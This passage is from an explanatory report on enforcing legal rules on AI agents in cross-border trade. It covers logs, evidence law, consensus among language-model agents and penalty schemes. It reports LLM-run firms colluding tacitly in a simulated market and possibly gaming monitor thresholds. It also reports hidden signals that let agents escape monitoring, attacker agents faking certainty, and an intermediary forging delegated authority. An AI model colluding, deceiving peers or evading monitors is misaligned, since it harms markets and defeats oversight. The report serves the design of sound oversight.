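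For the purchase, the payment company would sign a receipt for the payment instruction, and the German firm would sign one for the order. Each receipt would contain only hashes of the messages, so the retailer would have to keep the originals. If an employee changed $48,000 to $45,000 in the retailer's log, the order would no longer match either receipt.

Figuera found that creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28, excluding the time needed to send it to a public log. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes. Persuading services to issue receipts is harder, and Figuera reports that none did in 2026.

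Receipts can also be missing or unreliable. An agent that acts through a service that doesn't issue receipts leaves no receipt, and a service can collude with the company that runs the agent. The German firm also has an interest in the outcome. Its receipt for $48,000 is strong evidence against it if it later denies being paid. The receipt is much weaker evidence if the retailer says the agreed price was $38,000 and only the firm's own signature supports the higher figure.

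The operator of a public log can also withhold entries. If a search returns only ten of twenty receipts, all ten still verify. Figuera suggests publishing each receipt in several independent logs, downloading the whole log and searching it, or requiring the operator to sign a statement that the search results are complete. A false statement would at least be evidence against the operator.

### Two versions of the same log

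Suppose a marketplace shows the retailer a log in which the German firm's offer expired before the agent accepted it, and shows the German firm another log in which the offer was still open. Both logs can have valid chains and valid signatures.

The two companies can detect this by comparing their latest checkpoints. They can also ask independent witnesses to sign each new root. Before signing, a witness requires a consistency proof, a short set of hashes showing that the new log contains the old one unchanged. *Right to History* (2026) describes how Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses the same kind of proof.

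Witnesses help only if both companies rely on at least one honest witness in common. If the retailer trusted only witnesses in Singapore and the German firm trusted only those in Berlin, the marketplace could still keep a different log for each company.

### A record of approval is not a ruling

A complete and accurate log can show that a policy returned ALLOW, but the policy may misstate the law. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore treats an audit result as a signed claim about selected records, not as compliance itself. Preserving the facts behind each decision, such as the contract and the basis for the export, allows a court to apply the law to them.

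Records of human approval have similar limits. In Zhao's main example, an agent emails a document after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window, but the company's authorisation server has no record of permission. The click shows that something happened under that person's account. A server-issued permission naming the recipient and the document would be much better evidence of what the person approved, though it still wouldn't show that they understood it.

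### Evidence in American and European courts

If the dispute reaches a US federal court, the retailer first has to show that its log is authentic. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, added in 2017, let a qualified person do this with a written certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which the person can identify by comparing hashes. In a civil case, the certificate can come from Singapore if signing a false one would be a crime there.

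The log also has to satisfy the hearsay rule, which restricts the use of statements made outside court to prove that they are true. The rule covers statements by people, so in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that map coordinates generated automatically by software were not hearsay. A payment system's timestamp probably fits that reasoning, but it is less clear whether an agent's written explanation of its own conduct does. Entries typed by employees usually need an exception, such as the one for business records, and the other side can defeat that exception by showing the record is untrustworthy.

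A Vermont statute makes a record on a blockchain, a type of shared ledger, self-authenticating if it comes with a suitable declaration. The statute expressly excludes any presumption that the record's contents are true.

In the European Union, the eIDAS Regulation, which governs electronic signatures and related services, has covered electronic ledgers since May 2024. A court may not reject a ledger as evidence merely because it is electronic or lacks "qualified" status. Qualified ledgers are run by providers that a national authority has approved, and courts presume that their records are intact and in the right order. The other side can try to rebut this presumption, which doesn't cover whether the entries are true.

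Qualified timestamps are a simpler option. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed limits on agents, would periodically seal the root of its log with a qualified timestamp to obtain a presumption of integrity. A timestamp from a Singapore provider would carry that presumption only if the EU had recognised such services through an agreement or a formal decision. Otherwise, the retailer could submit the timestamp as ordinary evidence or buy timestamps from a qualified European provider.

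### Getting a record from abroad

Suppose German prosecutors suspect that the seller exported the contact file illegally, and they want logs that a cloud company stores in another country. From 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a service provider's establishment or representative in another, wherever the data is stored. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency.

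For most data beyond a customer's identity, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. German law just meets that threshold for knowingly and commercially passing on many people's non-public data without authority. Authorities must usually approach the company that controls the data before approaching its cloud host. The regulation excludes financial services, so it probably wouldn't cover the payment company's own log.

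Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators with a warrant or other suitable legal process can require a communications or cloud provider under American jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. Storing the German firm's log in Frankfurt therefore offers little protection if an American company controls the storage. But if only the German firm holds the decryption key, the provider cannot hand over anything readable.

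Such an order can put the provider in a difficult position, because Article 48 of the GDPR recognises a foreign order to transfer personal data only if it is based on an international agreement. The provider may still have another legal ground for the transfer. The CLOUD Act also authorises agreements that let partner countries request data directly from American providers, and the United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements.

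Both laws serve public authorities, so neither would help the retailer recover its money. If the retailer sues in Singapore, it can ask an American federal court under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code to order the payment company to produce its log, but the court has discretion to refuse. A contract that guarantees access to the relevant entries would be quicker, and could also specify their format and how long each company must keep them.

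### Permanent logs and erasure

A log that nobody can change is hard to reconcile with the right to erasure, which the woman in Munich invoked against the retailer. The best solution is to keep personal data out of the permanent part of the log and store only a hash of the data there.

A plain hash doesn't hide an email address, because somebody with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. The retailer should add a long random value to each address before hashing it, and store that value outside the chain. When someone asks for erasure, the retailer deletes the address and the random value. The hash stays in the chain, but nobody can practically test a guess against it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a related method that clears the encrypted contents of old entries but leaves the chain intact.

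Whether the remaining hash counts as personal data may depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. A ledger operator without the random value could use that ruling to argue that the hash isn't personal data in its hands, but the retailer couldn't do so while it still held the value.

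Erasure also removes evidence. *Auditable Agents* (2026) shows that a missing field can make it impossible to tell whether an action complied with a policy. Separate hashes for the price, the verdict and each person's details would limit the loss. After the retailer erased the woman's entry, an auditor could still confirm that the price was $48,000, but might be unable to check whether she had consented to the sale of her details.

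## Can rules be enforced by agreement among many parties?

Companies can enforce rules together if they agree beforehand on who checks for violations, what the penalty is and how to collect it. A sound procedure can also stop a dishonest minority from changing the result. But many parties can agree on something false, and they have little power over a member that can leave and rejoin under another name.

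"Consensus" can mean three kinds of agreement:

- Computers agree on a ledger. Each company runs the same program, and the programs settle which entries the shared record contains and in what order.
- AI agents agree on a judgement. Several language models discuss a question, such as whether a sales message is misleading, and try to reach one answer.
- Organisations agree on common rules. Companies accept the same terms, including penalties, before their agents deal with one another.

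The strongest guarantees cover computers that follow a fixed program. They don't apply to language models in a discussion or to companies that would profit from breaking a rule.

### How many faulty members can a ledger tolerate?

Suppose the retailer, the German firm and the payment company keep a shared ledger of the contact-file purchase. One of them may have a Byzantine fault, meaning it may do anything, including send different messages to different parties. For example, the German firm might tell the retailer that the deal is cancelled and the payment company that it is going ahead. When the other two compare messages, the retailer can't tell whether the German firm sent conflicting messages or the payment company is misreporting the one it received.

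With three members and unsigned messages, no procedure reliably solves this. Adding a fourth member, such as a marketplace, makes it solvable. In general, a group of n members can tolerate f Byzantine faults only if

```
n ≥ 3f + 1
```

so one fault requires four members, two require seven and three require ten. The computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved this in 1980. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, state the result for a network in which every member can message every other directly and messages arrive on time. Under those conditions, there is a procedure that brings all honest members to the same value. It needs at least f + 1 rounds of messages.

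Digital signatures would help because the payment company could show the retailer the German firm's signed message. But messages can arrive late on the internet, and nobody can tell a slow computer from one that has stopped. Ledger software designed for such delays needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, even with signatures.

With four members, such software typically adds an entry once three have signed it, so the ledger keeps working if one member stops responding. If at most one member is dishonest, it also can't accept two conflicting entries, because any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest and won't sign both.

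This procedure settles only what the ledger contains. If the German firm submits a signed statement that everyone in the file consented to its sale, all four copies will show the same statement, whether or not it is true. A three-to-one vote also should not decide whether a payment is lawful, because a company whose checkpoint enforces a law needs a veto.

One cause can produce several of the faults that the formula counts. If two of the four members rent servers from the same cloud company, a single failure there can push the number of faults past the limit. If three members are in Germany, a German court could order all three to sign the same entry, and three signatures are enough to control the ledger. A group that wants protection from any one government therefore has to spread its members across countries as well as companies.

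### Language models that have to agree

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave language models a much simpler task than judging a sales message. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on any one of those starting numbers. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds.

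Even without attackers, only 41.6% of groups succeeded. Most failures were timeouts in which the agents never settled, and they rarely agreed on an invalid number. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the smaller one. Its rate dropped from 75.4% to 59.1% when the prompt mentioned possible attackers, although there were none.

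Agreement became rarer still when one to four attackers joined a group of eight honest agents, again mostly because groups ran out of time. These attackers had to send everyone the same message, so they were weaker than the Byzantine members in the classical theory.

If there were no attackers, ordinary software could solve this task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. The groups failed because each model decided each time how to respond to the others.

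Anand and Pappas restored part of the fixed procedure in a test with 15 honest agents running a small Llama model, plus attackers that tried to pull the group towards high or low numbers. The classical condition allows up to seven attackers here (15 + 7 = 22 = 3 × 7 + 1). In one set of ten trials per condition, the honest agents agreed 70% of the time with no attackers, 10% with two and 30% with four. Software then removed the highest and lowest proposals, as many from each end as there were attackers, before each agent saw the rest. Agreement rose to 100% with two attackers and with four.

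The same filter could protect a group of evaluators. Suppose seven of them estimate the probability that the contact file breaks the export rule, and the retailer refers anything above 30% to a lawyer. Five honest evaluators answer 35%, 38%, 41%, 44% and 47%, and two compromised ones answer 0%. The plain average is about 29%, so the retailer would not refer the file. Removing the two lowest and two highest estimates leaves 35%, 38% and 41%, which are all above 30%, so the retailer refers it.

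If there are no more attackers than the filter allows for, every number it keeps lies within the range of the honest ones. An attacker can still pick a number inside that range, which does limited damage but might prevent exact agreement. The attackers in the experiment didn't know about the filter and pushed towards the extremes that it removes, so the perfect scores overstate how well the filter works. It still worked when the researchers set it for six attackers and there were only four, two or none, which is useful because a company rarely knows the exact number. But the method needs answers that software can sort from lowest to highest, and proposed contract clauses can't be sorted that way.

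### Why one study found much higher tolerance

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that a group of seven agents could give correct answers even when six were Byzantine, meaning faulty or malicious. The classical limit for a group of seven is two Byzantine members.

In this study, the "Byzantine" agents were mostly just less capable. The six faulty agents ran a weaker model than the honest agent, and the prompts printed in the paper include no instruction to deceive. Each task used ten questions, selected because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one tended to get them wrong. Agents could adopt a neighbour's answer if it came with higher confidence, and the group then chose the answer with the highest average confidence. When a trained classifier estimated confidence from the models' internal activity, the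 group answered every maths and safety question correctly. When the agents stated their own confidence, the group got 90–100% of the maths questions right but only 20–40% of the safety questions.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the confidence method against agents that gave wrong answers and always claimed to be certain. Four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem from a maths competition on their own. After they exchanged answers with three attackers, their accuracy fell to 10%.

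In another method tested, each agent scores the others' answers itself, discards up to three that score below its own and then reconsiders. Accuracy was far better, at 93%, but still slightly lower than if the honest agents had ignored everyone. Discussion helped more when the honest agents often made mistakes. In a test with smaller models and one attacker, discussion raised the accuracy of the stronger agents from 68% to 71% and that of the weaker ones from 43% to 60%. Discussion also takes a lot of computation, since seven agents need 91 model calls to discuss one question for six rounds.

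| Study | Models | Task and attackers | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and 14B | Choose one of the starting numbers; no attackers | All agents hold the same starting number | 41.6% |
| Anand and Pappas | Llama 3.2 3B | Choose any number from 0 to 50; two or four attackers | All honest agents hold the same number | 10–30% without the filter, 100% with it |
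| Zheng and colleagues | Pairs of stronger and weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 and Llama 3 | Answer selected questions; six of seven agents are weaker | The group's answer is correct | 100% using internal confidence |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Solve competition maths; three of seven agents attack | The honest agents' answers are correct | 10% using stated confidence, 93% using each agent's own scoring |

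These results are consistent with one another and with the classical theorem. In the number games, every number is equally good, so no agent can give the others a reason to change their choice. A maths problem has a correct answer that one honest agent can check, even if everyone else is wrong. Most compliance questions fall between the two, because there is evidence to discuss but qualified people may still disagree about it.

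The method with the best score would also be hard to use between companies. The retailer can't read the internal activity of the German firm's model, and the German firm can't either if it rents the model over the internet. Each company would have to rely on the other's stated confidence, which an attacker can fake.

Larger models may be better at reaching agreement, but a company doesn't have to depend on models agreeing with each other. It can ask several evaluators for separate verdicts and have an ordinary program count the votes.

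### Five checkers and one mistake

Counting votes works well if the evaluators make different mistakes. Suppose five evaluators each give the wrong verdict 10% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least three are wrong:

```
P(3 wrong) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.00810
P(4 wrong) =  5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9  = 0.00045
P(5 wrong) =      0.1⁵        = 0.00001
total                         = 0.00856, or about 0.9%
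```

Five identical evaluators that always give the same verdict are wrong 10% of the time, just as one would be, so the retailer gains no reliability by paying for the other four.

Real evaluators fall between these extremes. Suppose all five make the same mistake on 5% of messages, perhaps because they learned from similar text, and their other errors are independent. Each is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but the majority is wrong about 5.1% of the time, roughly six times as often as with full independence. Adding more evaluators of the same kind can't bring the rate below 5%.

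Using different models can reduce this overlap, but the earlier tests of paired agents suggest that models from different vendors can still make the same mistakes. The retailer should measure how often its evaluators are wrong on the same messages.

Evaluators also need separate evidence. Five unrelated models may all accept the German firm's false claim that everyone in the file consented if they all read it and it is well written. The retailer would learn more by contacting ten people from the file than by adding a sixth model.

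### A simulated market with penalties

Companies can also agree on rules instead of judgements, but a member may still profit from breaking them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how much penalties matter in that case, using the simulated market where a written ban had failed to stop collusion.

Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products. Every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. A product's price fell as the firms made more of it:

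```
price = α - (total quantity / β)
```

where α and β are fixed numbers that describe demand. Economists call this a Cournot market. The firms couldn't message each other, but each saw up to 30 rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and kept notes on its strategy. They could collude without a word by each taking one product, which left both with something close to a monopoly.

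The researchers calculated what two competing firms would produce if each made its best response to the other, then used two measures of how far each run departed from that. The first is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, which is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for an even split and 0.905 for a 95–5 split. If competition would have produced an even split, a 95–5 split counts as severe collusion. The second is how heavily each firm specialises in one product.

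Each of the six pairings of models had 15 runs per condition.

| | No governance | Written ban | Public rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban covered coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and it included a warning that someone might be monitoring the firms. Its effect was small and inconsistent. When two firms ran GPT-5 Mini, the average level of collusion rose under the ban from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties reduced the average level of collusion in all six pairings.

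### How the penalties worked

Before the first round, the software published a file listing every status a firm could have, what would change that status, and what each penalty was. A monitoring program, which did not use a language model, then checked the market data against fixed thresholds for high concentration, specialisation, simultaneous changes in output, and quantities that stayed unusually similar. A separate program imposed penalties, and could impose only those in the file.

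A first violation brought a warning, and continued violations brought fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. In the worst cases, the program could suspend a firm from the market for several rounds. A firm that improved its behaviour for two rounds earned a credit it could use to reduce its fine. Each round, both firms received a notice with their own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

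Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the pattern hadn't lasted long enough. All but nine runs had at least one warning or penalty.

The researchers express the aim as a condition for deterrence:

```
p × S ≥ Δπ
```

Here p is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, S is what the penalty costs the firm, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns a firm an extra $600 and the program penalises it half the time, the penalty has to cost at least $1,200.

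A border can reduce both the chance of a penalty (p) and its size (S). Suppose a regulator can get only half the evidence it would have at home, which halves the chance of a penalty, and can collect only half of each fine. It would then need fines four times as large to have the same deterrent effect.

### What a simulated duopoly cannot show

The experiment shows that this package of measures worked in this market, but not which measure was responsible. Firms under the penalties also received regular feedback and advice to diversify their production, while firms under the written ban received neither. A version with the same notices but no fines would help to separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice.

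The final results also relied on the same two measures as the monitoring program, concentration and specialisation. A firm that learned to keep both low while still holding back output would avoid penalties and look competitive in the results. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game the thresholds. The fall in profit doesn't rule this out, because it may come from the fines as well as from lower prices.

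The simulated firms also had few ways to collude secretly, since neither could bring in a partner, sign a side contract or send a private message. Agents in real markets can do all three. Reid and colleagues list hidden signals between agents as one way agents might escape monitoring. If two suppliers agreed that one would sell only in Europe and the other only in Asia, a regulator in Singapore might see just one supplier and no sign of an agreement.

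The simulated firms didn't have to agree to the rules either, because the researchers wrote them. A fined firm also couldn't leave or re-enter under a new name. Real companies in several countries would first have to agree on the thresholds and on who runs the program, and those likely to pay fines have a reason to argue for weak thresholds.

### AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way for agents with different owners to write and enforce their own rules. The rules are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when set conditions are met. Agents make the rules, ordinary software carries them out, and people settle disputes.

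An agent proposes how to divide a piece of work, including its budget, deadline and quality standard. A proposal needs five sponsors. After up to three rounds of discussion, the agents rank all the options, and at least 60% of them must take part. The software compares the options two at a time, and the one that wins the most comparisons becomes the plan. The software then checks the plan against limits that people have set, turns it into a smart contract using a template, and confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved.

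Agents bid for the resulting tasks, and the software weighs each bidder's price and reputation. A worker must submit a hash of its activity log before anyone evaluates the result, so it can't rewrite the log afterwards. If a monitor detects unusual behaviour, it freezes the task and refers the case to a panel of at least five people. The panel can stop an agent, lower its reputation or take some of its owner's deposit.

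The deposit partly solves the problem of collecting penalties across borders. A court in Singapore may struggle to collect a fine from a German company, but the smart contract already holds the money. If the German firm could take $48,000 and send nothing, and the system would catch this 80% of the time, the deposit would have to exceed $60,000 for cheating to lose money on average. Few small sellers could afford that. It would be cheaper for the contract to hold the retailer's payment until the file arrives, which removes most of what the seller could gain by cheating.

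Each agent has one vote regardless of its deposit, but a company might still buy 100 votes by paying 100 deposits, unless another rule caps them. The design includes a check for agents whose rankings are suspiciously similar, but agents running the same model may rank options alike without colluding. Ruan and Zhang also accept that small coalitions may escape detection.

They warn that a compromised model provider could affect every agent that uses its model, including agents meant to check one another, so they recommend using multiple providers. The design has no defence if the human panel is compromised and most agents are hostile.

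Ruan and Zhang pre-registered an experiment with up to 1,000 agents and specified which results would count against their design. Pre-registration makes later results more credible, but it isn't evidence that the design works.

### Reputation and exclusion

AgentCity updates an agent's reputation after each job:

```
new reputation = λ × old reputation + (1 - λ) × score for the job
```

Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.5, and λ determines how slowly it changes. If λ is 0.9, an agent that completes ten jobs perfectly reaches about 0.83. If it then cheats a customer and scores 0, it falls to about 0.74, and four more perfect jobs bring it back to 0.83. An agent could therefore do several small jobs honestly, cheat on a large one and recover quickly. Weighting scores by the value of the job, requiring a deposit or temporarily banning cheaters would help.

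Reputation also depends on a stable identity. An agent with a score of 0.3 would do better to register again and start at 0.5. AgentCity is meant to prevent this by tying each agent, and any agents it creates, to the same human owner. That works only if the owner can't register under a second name or through a new company. A legal registry could help expose these repeat registrations, but only among countries that accept its entries.

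A marketplace could instead start newcomers at zero, so that nobody gains by starting over. Honest newcomers would then struggle to get their first job, and established companies would face less competition.

It also matters whether the score is attached to the agent or to the company. If the German firm replaces its selling agent's language model overnight, the agent's record is little help in predicting how the new version will behave. A score for the company is more stable and gives the company a reason to test the new model, but it can hide a bad agent among many good ones.

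Exclusion is the strongest penalty most private groups have, but it does little harm to the German firm if it can sell the same file elsewhere the next day. Marketplaces could share lists of excluded companies, but then one false accusation could exclude a company from all of them. Competitors who agree to exclude a rival may also break competition law in the European Union or the United States. Publishing the grounds for exclusion and allowing appeals would reduce both risks.

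### Taking a decentralised organisation to court

The law still applies to a group that governs itself through software. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation. Members of such a group usually vote with digital tokens on how to run its software and spend its money. Ooki DAO's software let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices without the registration and customer checks that the CFTC said American law required.

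An ordinary company ran the software until 2021, when its founders transferred control to the DAO. According to the CFTC, the founders told the community that the transfer would protect the business from regulators.

The DAO had no registered office, so the CFTC delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The federal court also told the CFTC to serve the two founders, who held tokens. The court then ruled that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who act for a common purpose without forming a company. In June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

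*CFTC v Ooki DAO* is a limited precedent because the DAO never appeared in court to defend itself, so the court treated the CFTC's factual claims as true. The judgment was also against the organisation and didn't order individual token holders to pay.

In *Sarcuni v bZx DAO* (2023), people who had lost money in a hack of the DAO's predecessor argued that its token holders were partners, who can be personally liable for a partnership's debts. A federal court in California let the claim proceed without deciding whether it was correct.

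Both cases matter to a company whose agent votes in a system like AgentCity. If the law treats the agent's votes as the company's own, a court could find that the company is a member, even if no employee knew about a particular vote. The company might then be responsible for decisions made by strangers in other countries, even if the system is called decentralised.

Ooki's founders and former company were within reach of American authorities. If every member had been abroad and anonymous, enforcement would have been much harder for the CFTC, although a court could still have ordered American web hosts or payment companies to stop serving the group. Companies that share a ledger or a marketplace can avoid much of this uncertainty by forming a company to run it. The membership terms can then specify how much each member must contribute if something goes wrong and which country's courts will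 hear disputes.

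## What happens when the mechanisms are combined in one transaction?

Combining the mechanisms lets each company check the facts it knows best, and any of the three companies can stop the purchase before the money or the file moves. But passing all seven checks is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because most rules are covered by only one or two of the checks, and those often rely on the same piece of data.

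### From offer to settlement

Suppose the retailer, the German firm and the payment company have signed common terms. A conjunction clause requires all three companies' shares before the deal can go ahead. The terms also put the payment on hold for 24 hours, and the file stays in Germany during that time.

| Step | Who checks what | Evidence passed on | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | The retailer's evaluator reads the seller's messages for misleading claims | The messages and a score, to the retailer's lawyer | A misleading claim goes forward, or the lawyer reads a harmless one |
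| Export | The German firm's data protection officer reviews the lawful basis | A signed statement naming the buyer and the file's hash | Without the statement, the file can't leave |
| Acceptance | The retailer's fixed check reads the current limit, and a manager approves the exact terms | A signed order for $48,000 | If the software can't read the limit, a person decides |
| Delegation | The payment company checks that its agent received no more authority than the purchasing agent had | The chain of signed permissions | A missed excess could let the agent overspend |
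| Sanctions | The payment company compares the verified account holder with the current list | A signed verdict | Its sanctions staff handle an unknown account holder |
| Hold | Each company repeats its own check before the 24 hours end | Three new verdicts | An unanswered question extends the hold |
| Settlement | Each checkpoint releases its share, then the money and the file move | Signed receipts and the latest hash of each log | One may move without the other |

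All this evidence has to refer to the same deal. If the German firm adds 200 names after the officer's review, the file's hash no longer matches the signed statement, and the firm's software should block the transfer.

At settlement, the payment could go through while the file transfer fails. Das (2026) warns in *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* that a local check can't make a remote action atomic (so that either all of its effects happen or none do). The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It has no standing as a standard, expires in March 2027, and includes an instruction to cite it only as "work in progress".

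Das lists several partial remedies. One is an idempotency key, a unique number attached to a request. If the payment company's confirmation gets lost and the retailer's software repeats the request, the company recognises the number and doesn't pay another $48,000. Another is a release key. The German firm could send an encrypted file in advance and supply the key once the money arrives. But an encrypted file may still count as exported personal data, so the firm would need its officer's approval before sending it.

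### Germany allows the sale and Singapore refuses it

Suppose the officer and the payment company have both approved, and the purchasing agent has already requested the payment. The retailer's lawyer then phones ten people from the file. Eight say they never agreed to share their details, so the retailer refuses the purchase.

The refusal prevails, because the German approval only permits the firm to sell and doesn't oblige anyone to buy. The common terms should make the order binding only when the hold ends, to avoid a breach of contract. How far the payment has progressed determines what the retailer can still prevent.

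| State of the payment | What the retailer can do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Requested but not accepted | Revoke the payment agent's authority | The payment company rejects the request |
| Accepted and waiting in a queue | Revoke the authority and cancel the payment order itself | The payment stops if every system that could send it has stopped |
| On hold | Cancel under the common terms | The retailer keeps its money |
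| Settled | Ask for a refund or start a dispute | The outcome depends on the German firm, the payment system or a court |

An order already waiting in the queue is the hardest case, because the payment company may have checked the agent's authority when it accepted the order, and a later revocation would then have no effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that also covers actions the software has already admitted. Under the protocol, the software must let them finish, attach them to another authority that is still valid, or block their effects, as the retailer would want for this payment.

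The retailer should also ask the payment company to confirm that no gateway can still carry out the payment order, not only that it received the revocation. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) argues that a message acknowledging a revocation doesn't prove that every gateway has acted on it. If the company has three gateways and one was offline, that gateway could still send the money.

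Another approach is to check authority again just before payment. *AgentCap* (2026), a system of signed permissions for agents, accepts a delegation only if every permission in the chain is valid at the same moment, and never relies on a stored result from an earlier check. Das proposes a blunter method, in which each permission carries the number of the policy in force when the software issued it. When the retailer moves from policy 204 to 205, every permission numbered 204 stops working. This would cancel permissions the retailer had forgotten, but would also halt its lawful purchases until the software issued new permissions.

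A payment can also remain authorised after a revocation. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before its organisation withdraws the grant to the agent's manager. The export must stop if the agent's permission came only through that manager, but it may proceed if someone else independently granted the same permission. The two situations can look identical until the withdrawal, so the software has to record who granted each permission. In the purchase, the retailer's finance director might have separately authorised the payment agent to pay German suppliers. Revoking the purchasing agent's authority would then not be enough to stop the $48,000 payment.

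After settlement, the retailer's options depend on the payment system. A card network has a dispute process, but Algithami notes that a finalised blockchain payment can't be rolled back. The retailer would then have to persuade the German firm to send a new payment back.

### How much does a second check add?

Two checks let a violation through only if both miss it:

```
P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)
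```

As with the two evaluators described earlier, two checks that each miss 5% of violations together miss 0.25%, or 25 out of 10,000, if their errors are independent. If they miss exactly the same violations, together they miss 5%, or 500. If the second check misses 40% of the violations that got past the first, together they miss 2%, or 200.

A company can estimate the overlap by running both checks on the same planted violations, but it needs many of them. With 400, the first check would miss about 20, and only those 20 show how often the second check catches what the first misses.

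A second check also blocks more lawful transactions. In the first section's example of 1,000 purchases, a single check let through one violation and blocked 49 lawful purchases. With a second, independent check of the same quality, about 0.05 violations would get through, but about 96 lawful purchases would be blocked. The retailer would prevent roughly one more violation but wrongly block 47 more purchases. That may be worthwhile when the risk is an unlawful data export, but not when the agent is buying office supplies.

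This arithmetic applies only to checks of the same rule. A sanctions check, however accurate, won't catch an unlawful export. Sorting the purchase's checks by rule shows that some rules have few checks.

| Rule | Checks before settlement | What those checks have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The fixed check, the manager's approval and the ceiling on the delegated authority | The limit stored in the retailer's system |
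| Export of personal data | The evaluator and the data protection officer | The German firm's description of the file |
| Sanctions | The fixed check, plus staff review of uncertain cases | The verified name of the account holder |
| Keeping records | None | Not applicable |

The spending limit has the most protection, although it's the retailer's own rule and the easiest to check. Breaking the export rule could do the most harm to people outside the three companies, but its enforcement depends on a model and one person. The duty to keep records begins with the purchase and runs for five years, so no check before settlement can show that the retailer will meet it.

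### One wrong field

Suppose the German firm's database mislabels the contact file as company data, and the selling agent copies the label into its offer. The evaluator then has no reason to doubt a claim about consent, because consent matters much less for company data. The officer sees the same label in the summary and therefore approves the file in a few seconds. The export check also relies on the label and returns ALLOW. The log then preserves the wrong label with a valid signature.

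To catch the error, the retailer or the officer needs separate evidence, such as a check of 50 randomly chosen entries or a scan of the file for names and email addresses.

Checks that rely on the same secret key can also fail together. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested a prototype that passes delegated requests along a chain of agents. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack. The remaining test showed that it didn't check whether each agent passed on less authority than it had received. In a separate experiment, an authorised intermediary changed the authority described in a request and produced valid evidence for the altered version. This was possible because several parties shared the secret key that protected the evidence, and anyone who can verify evidence with such a key can also forge it. If the three companies used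 this method, the payment agent could raise its limit from $48,000 to $58,000 and every later check would accept the change. A signature that only the retailer can produce would prevent this.

### Project Mandala

The closest working system for combining several countries' rules is Project Mandala, a banking experiment. It is a collaboration between the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, and the central banks of Australia, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea. It addresses the same problem of proving to a foreign company that a payment has passed the required checks, but it does not use AI agents. BIS's *Streamlining cross-border transaction compliance* (2024) reports on the first phase.

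Each bank runs its own software, called a node. The sending bank enters the two countries, the type of transaction and the amount. Its node retrieves the matching rules, including any that the receiving bank or a central bank has supplied, and makes a checklist. For each item, the node produces a proof or a signature, and the money moves only when every item has one.

The project used three techniques, depending on who held the data:

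- For public sanctions lists, the sending bank produces a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the check. The proof includes a hash of the list, so the receiving bank can tell which version the sender used.
- For a receiving bank's private list, the two banks compare encrypted data and learn whether the customer is on it, without showing each other the customer's details or the list.
- For limits on foreign borrowing, the sending bank and the central bank jointly calculate whether a loan would exceed the limit, again without exchanging their figures.

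The first software used for private lists couldn't fully protect the data from a bank that broke the protocol, so the project added a version that stops when it detects suspected misconduct.

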